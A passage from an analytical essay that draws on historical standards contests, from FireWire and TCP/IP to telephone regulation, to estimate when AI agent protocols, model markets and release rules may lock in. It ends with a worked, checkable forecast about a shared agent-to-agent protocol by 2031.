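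Apple's FireWire is a clear example outside the 38 choices. *Factors for winning format battles* (van de Kaa and de Vries, 2014) recounts that Apple began developing FireWire, a fast connection for cameras and other devices, in 1986. Apple's 1998 iMac had two ports for the rival USB standard and none for FireWire. Many more USB-only devices followed, and FireWire survived mainly in equipment that needed fast connections.

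Both false alarms concerned TCP/IP. The Defense Department, which had paid for it, agreed in 1985 to move to OSI, but universities already ran TCP/IP on their own computers and did not need the department's support. In 1992 the internet's governing board recommended replacing IP with a protocol based on an OSI one, but the internet's engineers refused. A sponsor's change of mind is a better warning when users depend on the sponsor.

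### Gateways

A gateway can end a contest between standards by letting people join the larger network without replacing their equipment, which can also keep the losing standard in use for decades.

The rotary converter appeared in 1887, five to nine years before alternating current won long-distance transmission. It also helped direct current survive, and New York's utility went on expanding its direct-current network until 1928. Travel adaptors have likewise helped national plugs survive, and network address translation has done the same for IPv4.

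Gateways don't always help their sponsors. A $25 adapter let existing television sets receive CBS's broadcasts, but the company's colour system still failed.

In *The Emergence of De-facto Standards*, Simon den Uijl sorted 36 influences on standards contests by whether they affect a customer's choice directly or indirectly. He put gateways in the indirect group, which fits these cases, where a gateway's effect depended on what it let people keep.

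Digital products may make gateways more common. Pitt Chronicle's *Technological Advances Are Creating Markets That Support Multiple Digital Standards* reports on research that advises firms to license their products to one another and enlarge the market instead of spending heavily to win a standards war.

### The cost of replacing what people own

The cost of moving users to a new standard matters more than the number of users. The FCC moved the FM band in 1945, when $10 converters for all of the roughly 400,000 owners of FM sets would have cost about $4 million. The cost of adapting television sets to CBS's colour broadcasts was already far larger in 1950 and grew by about $16 million a month that year, and CBS's system lost in 1953.

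However, people have paid for expensive changes when someone stood to gain from them. Southern California Edison could recover from a large business the cost of moving its customers to 60 Hz, and the switch to digital television freed frequencies that the American government could auction.

Nobody has had a comparable reason to pay for CBS's adapters or for a common European plug. It is therefore more useful to compare the cost of converting with what a single payer could gain, though that gain is harder to estimate than the number of sets in use.

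### Requests for regulation

A firm that expects to lead its market may prefer regulation to competition, especially if the regulator will keep newcomers out. Samuel Insull asked for state regulation of electricity in 1898, and Theodore Vail proposed the same for telephones in 1907. These requests gave the longest warnings in the table, 9 to 18 years.

These offers came from only two men, though, and both ran businesses with expensive networks and local rivals. No comparable offers came before the window closed in broadcasting or before the American government withdrew from the internet backbone. False alarms may also be missing from the record because requests that failed attracted little interest.

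The terms a firm proposes also matter. Edison's company had more stations than Westinghouse when it campaigned for legal limits on voltage to restrict its rival. It offered no control over its own prices, and the campaign failed. Insull and Vail offered to let officials set their rates in return for protection from competitors, which gave governments something to gain.

### Falling numbers of competitors

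Firms leave when they no longer expect to catch up. The number of American places with rival telephone exchanges was falling in 1911, at least ten years before competition ended. The leading independent DSL companies went bankrupt in 2001, four years before the FCC stopped requiring telephone companies to share their broadband lines.

Western Union left the telephone business in 1879 and Netscape gave up its independence in 1998, but both departures were misleading signs of a closing window. New competitors entered the telephone market once Bell's patents had expired, and the browser market once somebody had produced a better browser.

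The number of hard disk makers peaked in the same year that the first complete standard design appeared, so the peak gave no advance warning. The features of new products were more informative. Christensen and colleagues found that the share of new models with a sealed housing rose from 1% in 1975 to 12% in 1980 and 88% in 1985.

Even those shares could mislead, because makers could still turn away from a popular design. In 1982, 42% of new models moved their reading heads with stepper motors, which were cheap but could move only in fixed steps. The motors couldn't adjust as disks expanded and shrank with temperature, so makers had to leave wide gaps between tracks of data. By 1987 most had returned to an older kind of motor that could adjust continuously.

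Murmann and Frenken add that the usual rise and fall in the number of firms does not seem to occur in computers or telecommunications. Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant design causes firms to leave or results from their leaving.

### Laws that protect existing holdings

Once owners have lasting legal rights, changing a technology's course means buying them out or taking their property. But a law that grants such rights gives little warning, because it usually closes the window itself. Competition between American telephone companies ended within three years of the 1921 Act that let them merge.

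A legal right can also be weaker than it looks. The Chicago court that protected WGN's frequency in November 1926 seemed to create private property in the airwaves, but Congress ruled that out three months later. Britain's Electricity Act of 1926 left local networks with their owners, but Parliament nationalized them 22 years later.

American radio shows the opposite problem. Licences gave broadcasters no lasting claim to a frequency, yet the large commercial stations kept their places. Station prices were a better sign than the law that the window was closing. The *Chicago Tribune* was already paying for a scarce channel in 1924, 4 to 10 years before the contest over commercial dominance ended.

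### Backing from governments and large buyers

A large buyer can give a standard enough users to attract everyone else. But this sign produced five false alarms, the most in the table, and five correct warnings.

In 1985 the Defense Department backed OSI while the National Science Foundation backed TCP/IP. The foundation's choice better indicated which standard would prevail, because universities could act on it immediately.

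The other correct warnings came from organizations that controlled the networks. The Niagara company ordered alternating-current generators, and California's regulators could order a utility to change its frequency. Europe's telephone operators promised to build GSM networks, and Verizon chose LTE for its own network. By contrast, the FCC approved CBS's colour system but could not make manufacturers produce sets for it. It also chose Magnavox's AM stereo system in 1980 but later withdrew the choice.

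Organizations that controlled a technology sometimes still failed to make it the standard. Japan's public broadcaster spent decades developing analogue high-definition television before digital methods overtook it, and Sprint built a WiMAX network that it soon decided to abandon.

Formal approval by a standards body is even weaker evidence that a window was closing. In *TPSM Standardization* (2004), the software developer Tim Bray compared a sample of technologies and found that formal standardization predicted neither success nor failure. He called the personal computer a "standards wasteland" because IBM's engineers had designed the hardware and Microsoft's had designed the software.

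### Suarez's stages

The management scholar Fernando Suarez, who had studied dominant designs with Utterback, divided contests for dominance into stages in 2004. As den Uijl explains, five milestones mark them:

| Milestone | Closest measure used for the 38 choices |
|---|---|
| A firm or research group begins applied research | None |
| The first working prototype appears | Start of the demonstration clock |
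| The first commercial product goes on sale | Start of the service clock |
| One design becomes the clear front runner | None |
| One design becomes dominant | Closing date |

Between the first sale and the end of the contest, the only possible sign that the window was closing was the emergence of a front runner. Its larger installed base tends to attract more buyers, but Suarez did not claim that the front runner always wins. The outcome also depends on how fast competitors improve and how fast the market grows.

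The final stage before a standard locks in can be very short, which leaves little warning. In den Uijl's history of high-definition video discs, research began in 1986 and the first players went on sale in 2006. The decisive battle between Blu-ray and HD-DVD ran from 2007 to 2008, about a year after 21 years of preparation. For MP3 music files, the comparable stage lasted from 2000 to 2009.

In three of the contests described earlier, the front runner also lost. Edison's direct current, the phone standard CDMA2000 and Netscape's browser all led at first and then fell behind. Local area networks and TCP/IP, however, were ahead of their rivals at least four years before they won. A lead seems most reliable when products have stopped changing quickly, but five examples are too few to establish that.

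Den Uijl applied the stages to three contests in retrospect, which tests how well they describe events but not whether they predict them. He left chance out of his final framework because it could affect any of the other influences at any time, and he concluded that contests are partly unpredictable.

### Factors in format battles

Van de Kaa, van den Ende and colleagues (2011) tried to list everything that might decide a contest. *Factors for winning interface format battles* reviewed 127 publications and found 29 factors, including the sponsor's money and reputation, the quality of the format, pricing, the number of existing users and support from regulators.

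Most of the 29 factors help to explain which format wins. Six of them concern the market and bear more directly on when a window closes. Network effects and users' tendency to copy one another make it more likely that one format will dominate. Many competing formats, uncertainty, rapid technical change and high switching costs tend to prevent or delay that dominance. Uncertain buyers, for instance, postpone purchases, and new versions may arrive before any format has won.

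Only 15 of the 127 publications in the review tested their claims with quantitative data. None measured the effect of a regulator or a powerful outside backer, although 20 publications predicted that such a backer would help. In one counterexample from the review, IBM backed token ring networks, but they did not become dominant.

The review did not establish how much weight each factor deserves, so the list cannot forecast a winner when the factors favour different contenders. Van de Kaa and de Vries then applied the list to three finished contests, including FireWire against USB, and interviewed 15 people. Every winner had committed sponsors, supporters from several industries and many compatible products. The winners also had more factors in their favour, but van de Kaa and de Vries warn against just counting factors, because a few can decide the result. They suspect that each contest is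 different and that general weights do not exist. They acknowledge that people who know who won may overrate the winner's strengths.

In a larger retrospective study, *Strategic Maneuvering of Technological Factors and Emergence of De Facto Standards*, Zane, Yamada and Kurokawa examined 78 cases in 39 Japanese and American markets. They found that technical superiority mattered throughout, while the benefit of sharing a technology with other firms seemed to depend on the kind of competition. Technical quality is therefore a reasonable thing to look for, though it is much easier to recognize once a contest is over.

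One application did come before the outcome was known. For *The Battle between Battery and Fuel Cell Powered Electric Vehicles*, Van de Kaa, Scholten and colleagues (2017) sent a survey to more than 100 experts and received 18 usable responses. Each expert picked the most and least important factors in a group and scored the others against them from 1 to 9. The researchers turned the scores into weights and concluded that battery cars were more likely to win. This was an easy forecast, because battery cars already had a head start and could use the existing electricity grid. A convincing test would need many forecasts, made while the contests were still close, and a comparison with always picking the technology that was ahead at the time.

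### What people could see at the time

Some officials noticed that time was running out, including Senator Howell in 1926 over radio frequencies, and the FCC in 1945 over FM and in 1950 over colour television. In each case they were watching the growth of investments that anyone could count or at least estimate.

People were much worse at judging which technology would win. Edison dismissed alternating current when Westinghouse already had dozens of stations. A 1991 report on the federal purchasing rule treated TCP/IP as on its way out, about four years before the government dropped the rule.

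Other signs become clear only later. A peak in the number of firms is visible only after several years of decline. In 1985, nobody could have known that the National Science Foundation's rule would matter more than the Defense Department's. Makers of data exchanges whose sales were growing would have needed their rivals' figures to see that they were losing market share.

Companies also have an interest in making a contest look finished. Blu-ray's promoters ran a campaign declaring the format war over while HD-DVD was still competing, because buyers who believed it would choose Blu-ray and help make it true. Apple's decision to sell a computer without a port for FireWire, its own standard, was harder to dismiss than a public statement of confidence, because Apple was giving up sales of FireWire equipment.

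## What the record suggests for artificial intelligence

Different parts of artificial intelligence (AI) will probably lock in at different times, as they did with radio and the internet. Developers are choosing standards for connecting AI systems to other software, a few companies are competing to supply the best systems, and governments are still deciding who may release them.

The service clock could reasonably start in June 2020, when the American company OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3, or in November 2022, when it opened ChatGPT to the public. GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions. At the end of 2026, commercial AI is therefore about six years old by the first date and four by the second.

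### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding, checking and paying an invoice. To do this, it has to connect to other software. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools would take 1,000 connectors if developers wrote one for each pair, but only 110 with a shared protocol, because each application and each tool would need just one.

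The American company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that the main software kits for using MCP were being downloaded close to 500 million times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at more than 400 million, four times that at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of users. Still, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all support MCP in their cloud services.

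MCP's designers can still change it drastically. Under the old rules, an application and a server began by exchanging setup messages, and the server could issue a session number. Later requests had to include that number and failed if they reached a machine that did not recognize it. Since July 2026, each request has carried everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new version a break with the earlier standard.

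Before that version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy on removing features, and changes could arrive without warning. Its designers now promise at least twelve months' notice, which suggests that users have begun to make investments worth protecting. Developers may be settling on MCP as the protocol for tools while much of its content is still open to change.

In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new body's top-tier members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter who doubted that MCP was ready, pointing out that Kubernetes, a widely used program for running cloud software, was already proven when it became the central project of a similar foundation. By August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer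 than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

Agents also need to communicate with each other, and Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to send it tasks. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A that August. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026, and A2A joined the same foundation as MCP five months later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese phone maker Huawei among the companies supporting it. Another project, AGNTCY, changed its software in 2025 to work with both A2A and MCP, according to The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY to Build the Open Internet* (2025).

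Older standards bodies are also working on AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, which sets standards for the web, in their AI work. If that holds, the two bodies are unlikely to repeat the contest between TCP/IP and OSI, which were designed to do the same job.

The American government has so far let industry lead. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, shared software, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's work was still at an early stage that autumn. Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* was the second in a series of posts on how to identify agents and control what they may do, and a draft vocabulary for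 attacks on AI systems, announced by NIST (2026), is open for comment until 18 December. MCP's designers are also changing how applications identify themselves, so the way agents are identified looks less settled than the way they connect to tools.

Companies that follow the official standards for the EU's AI Act are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to produce these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The American OSI rule ran into a similar problem when it took effect before agencies had many certified products to buy.

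### Model makers, chips and clouds

First place among language models changes hands quickly. On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. On 17 November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But all three companies stayed near the top, so the group of leading companies could become stable even if first place keeps changing.

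The choice between public and private development looks closer to settled. Kim cites a Stanford University estimate that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024.

Brookings divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can use it to hold back competitors in the next. In February 2026, Brookings saw early signs that models were becoming interchangeable, partly because customers wanted to move between them and open models were pushing prices down. It expects developers to build their models into office software and other applications, where customers find it harder to leave. AT&T made a similar move into local service after competition cut the profits on long-distance calls.

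CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors, is the closest thing to a standard in chips. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes it as a de facto standard that was at one point almost indispensable for advanced models, but also cites a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bypassed it for some functions. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports that DeepSeek now serves substantial traffic on Huawei's processors. Nvidia therefore still has a well-backed rival, at least in China.

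China has far less computing capacity than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight AI models, which developers publish for others to download and run, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Removing them later would take years, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Its writers want to bar the models from federal contract work, so they have reason to stress how hard later removal would be.

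### Who may release a model

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

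Even if Lawfare is right, the question is still open because the framework depends on executive branch decisions. A later president could reverse them, as successive FCC majorities reversed one another's decisions on net neutrality.

Congress has not chosen between very different proposals. In February 2026, Brookings counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) describes a later bill that would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that a draft Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

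The European Commission has had firmer powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests at issue. The Act's reach may depend on how the first cases end, as Section 230's did in America.

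### The warning signs so far

| Sign | Evidence by December 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A losing standard's sponsor takes up the rival | IBM's agent protocol merged into A2A | The choice of agent protocol may be closing |
| A gateway appears | AGNTCY works with both A2A and MCP | Little, since gateways can also keep rivals alive |
| The installed base costs too much to replace | Warning that removing Chinese models would take years | Possible closing, on an interested party's evidence |
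| Leading firms ask to be regulated | Anthropic's draft bill | Possible closing, but past lead times were 9 to 18 years |
| The number of competitors falls | No clear fall among the leading developers | Still open |
| A law turns existing holdings into lasting rights | None in the American framework | Still open |
| A large buyer or government backs one side | Cloud companies support MCP and A2A | Weak, given five past false alarms |

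The merger of IBM's protocol is probably the best evidence, because IBM gave up its own product. Joining a foundation is less convincing, since a company can belong to several at once.

### What earlier windows imply

The 38 earlier choices can provide a starting estimate for AI. The table repeats the service-clock calculation for windows that were still open when the technology was as old as AI is now. For AI, the five years after that age would run to the end of 2031.

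| Comparison cases | AI counted from 2022 (open after 4 years) | AI counted from 2020 (open after 6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| All windows | 8 of 28 closed (29%) | 6 of 25 closed (24%) |
| Standards | 3 of 13 (23%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Market structure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Legal rules | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Radio and later | 8 of 16 (50%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Telephone and electricity | 0 of 12 (0%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

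Moving the start from 2022 to 2020 changes most rows by five to twelve percentage points, much less than changing the comparison cases does. Counting MCP from its launch two years ago gives 27% on all windows, close to the other two figures.

The rows for standards and legal rules are based on so few cases that the gap between them may be due to chance. Different decisions about AI also fit different rows. Developers choosing a protocol resemble the engineers who adopted TCP/IP, while a government deciding whether to license models is more like Congress when it passed the Radio Act of 1927.

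### Reasons to expect shorter windows

Faster adoption brings lock-in sooner in Arthur's model. His evenly split market takes ten years on average to lock in at 250 sales a year. If sales quadrupled every year from that level, as MCP's downloads have recently done, it would take a little over two years.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. A developer with better models could use them to build still better ones, much as Google used its search data to improve its results.

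*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a similar effect in software engineering. AI agents now plan, write and test programs, so companies that rely on them may come to depend on whoever supplies the agents, computing power and accumulated data. Schieferdecker expects this to create new path dependencies, though the chapter is an argument about where the industry is heading and does not measure how hard customers find it to leave their suppliers.

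Rapid improvement can also keep a contest open, since buyers have less reason to commit to a model that a competitor may soon overtake. The recent changes at the top of the rankings fit this better than they fit a runaway lead, in which one company would hold first place through several rounds of its competitors' releases.

### Reasons to expect longer windows

Customers can often replace one language model with another more easily than a telephone company could replace its exchanges. Both models accept instructions in ordinary language, and a shared protocol can connect either one to the same tools. A company that switches still has to rewrite some instructions and test the results, and it may lose features that only its old supplier offers. Switching probably gets harder as the company builds more of its work around one supplier's agents.

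AI can also write converters between incompatible systems. In Arthur's model, a converter that passes on half the benefit of each sale to the rival system doubles the lead needed for lock-in. If AI wrote one that passed on 90%, the lead would rise tenfold, from 50 sales to about 500, and the average wait for lock-in would rise from 2,500 sales to about 250,000. The 90% is an assumption, used here to illustrate how much accurate conversion could delay lock-in.

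Even with a good converter, people may still choose poorly later. Network address translation, for example, reduced the pressure to move to IPv6. AI-written converters might likewise keep several agent protocols in use, or keep a poor one going after a better one appears.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that institutions will absorb AI slowly even if its abilities improve fast. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy. Products spread only as fast as people and organizations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked.

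The argument that slow adoption leaves time to shape a technology applies better to some choices than to others. Hospitals and courts may take many years to adopt AI, which would give governments time to write rules for those uses. But a few software companies can agree on a protocol for AI agents long before most hospitals use them, just as European telephone operators agreed on the GSM standard before anyone could buy a GSM phone.

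### Lessons others have drawn from history

*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) warns that the chance to coordinate AI standards and rules may be closing rapidly. It cites the telegraph convention of 1865, when delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards before incompatible systems had become entrenched. It also describes the EU's INSPIRE directive of 2007, which set detailed formats for environmental data. The formats suited fixed datasets but not live sensors or machine learning, and the Netherlands had to build costly software to work around them.

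The telegraph case supports agreeing on standards early, while INSPIRE shows the danger of agreeing on too much detail. Faveri and colleagues recommend early standards that governments can revise, as a European project did for the definition of a nanomaterial. This is sensible advice, but they do not estimate when the chance to shape the technology will end.

Mueller and Yoo prefer voluntary standards written by industry, researchers and civil society to traditional regulation, because they expect these groups to adapt faster and work across borders. They acknowledge that companies can ignore the standards or capture the process. The internet's history supports their view on technical protocols, but less so on access, because early internet providers relied on regulation of the telephone companies.

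Looking back at the 1996 Telecommunications Act, Brookings argues that regulators should guarantee fair access to computing power and models before addressing safety and other harms, because officials cannot audit systems they cannot see or test. This order is debatable, since a dangerous model might do harm before a competition rule took effect, and Brookings itself makes access subject to safety and national security.

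Kim objects to the comparison with the internet because private firms built the leading AI models with their own money and without a public design. She prefers the example of genetically modified crops, where governments decided what could enter the food supply and who had to show that it was safe, though they did not build the technology. On this view, a government could still set terms for AI in public services, credit or hiring, even after missing its chance to design the models.

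*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a perfect match. Vermeer thinks AI that poses serious risks and needs scarce, trackable equipment might suit international controls like those on nuclear technology, while low-risk AI might suit the internet's lighter arrangements. The right comparison therefore depends on facts about AI that may change. The nuclear case also shows that forecasts of how a technology will spread can be wrong. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave its weapons up.

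Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, divided the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography into phases of emergence, commercialization, and consolidation and conflict. Before the recent AI boom, she predicted that the state would try to control AI more, using tools such as export controls. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026 fits that forecast well.

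Her timings are less useful because they vary widely. The commercial phase lasted about 9 years for aerospace, 10 for cryptography and 21 for biotechnology. She dated the start of AI's commercial phase to 2013, so if it lasted as long as one of these, the third phase would start anywhere from 2022 to 2034.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses historical analogies only to suggest possibilities. It argues that AI's path may branch or reverse because people will organize against it, and that their expectations can change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a widely believed forecast that AI will soon stop being open to shaping could prompt a rush to settle its standards or a campaign to keep them open.

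Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, wants governments to correct mismatches between investment, computing capacity and real economic gains before they lock in. He does not test his conceptual framework on data. Like Collingridge, he gives a reason to act early but does not show how to recognize the last good time to act.

### Writing a forecast that someone can check

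"Will AI standards be locked in by 2031?" is a poor forecasting question because two people could agree on every fact and still answer differently. The closing rule can't settle the answer in time, since it requires a result to last twenty years and couldn't be fully applied until 2051. A forecast needs a proxy for closing that can be checked sooner.

A question about whether MCP will become the usual way to connect AI to tools would also be poor, because it may already have done so. Communication between agents is a better subject. The foundation's announcement about A2A in August 2026 names no product from OpenAI or Anthropic that supports it. The question could read:

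*On 31 December 2031, will Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the same published protocol for passing tasks between agents from different companies, with none of them supporting a competing one?*

It also needs rules for doubtful cases:

- The judge relies on each company's public developer documentation on that date, and ignores features marked as experimental.
- Later versions count as the same protocol if they come from the same organization or its successor.
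- If another firm has bought one of the five, the buyer takes its place. A company that no longer sells AI services drops out.
- If the documentation does not settle the matter, the answer is no.

The estimate starts from all the earlier windows and then makes three adjustments.

| Step | From 2022 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier windows that closed in the next five years | 8 of 28 (29%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
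| Add Microsoft's temporary dominance in browsers | 9 of 28 (32%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Double the odds because IBM's protocol merged into A2A | 49% | 44% |
| Halve the odds because one company can hold out | 32% | 28% |

The first adjustment accounts for the shorter test. Microsoft's browser would have looked like the winner eight years after browsers reached the public, and the question does not require a result to last.

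Doubling the odds assumes that rival sponsors change sides twice as often before a closing as at other times. A chance of 9 in 28 means odds of 9 to 19 in favor, which double to 18 to 19, or a 49% chance. The big cloud companies' support for A2A does not raise the estimate further, because such backing has often misled people.

The last adjustment halves the odds because the requirement is strict. Any one of the five companies could keep its own protocol, and AI-written converters would make that cheaper. The size of the reduction is a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably choose a smaller one.

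The result is about 30% whether the count starts in 2020 or 2022. Using only radio and later technologies for comparison gives 46% from 2020 and 56% from 2022. Using only standards gives 18% from 2020 and 23% from 2022, because the browser case no longer counts. A forecaster should publish the range from 18% to 56% alongside the single figure, because the result depends on which cases are used, and the historical record cannot settle that choice.

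If the question named A2A as the winner, the 32% would have to be multiplied by the chance that A2A would be the common protocol. An 80% chance would lower it to 26%. If OpenAI or Anthropic launched a competing protocol and won customers for it, the reason for doubling the odds would largely disappear, and the 2022 figure would fall to about 19%.
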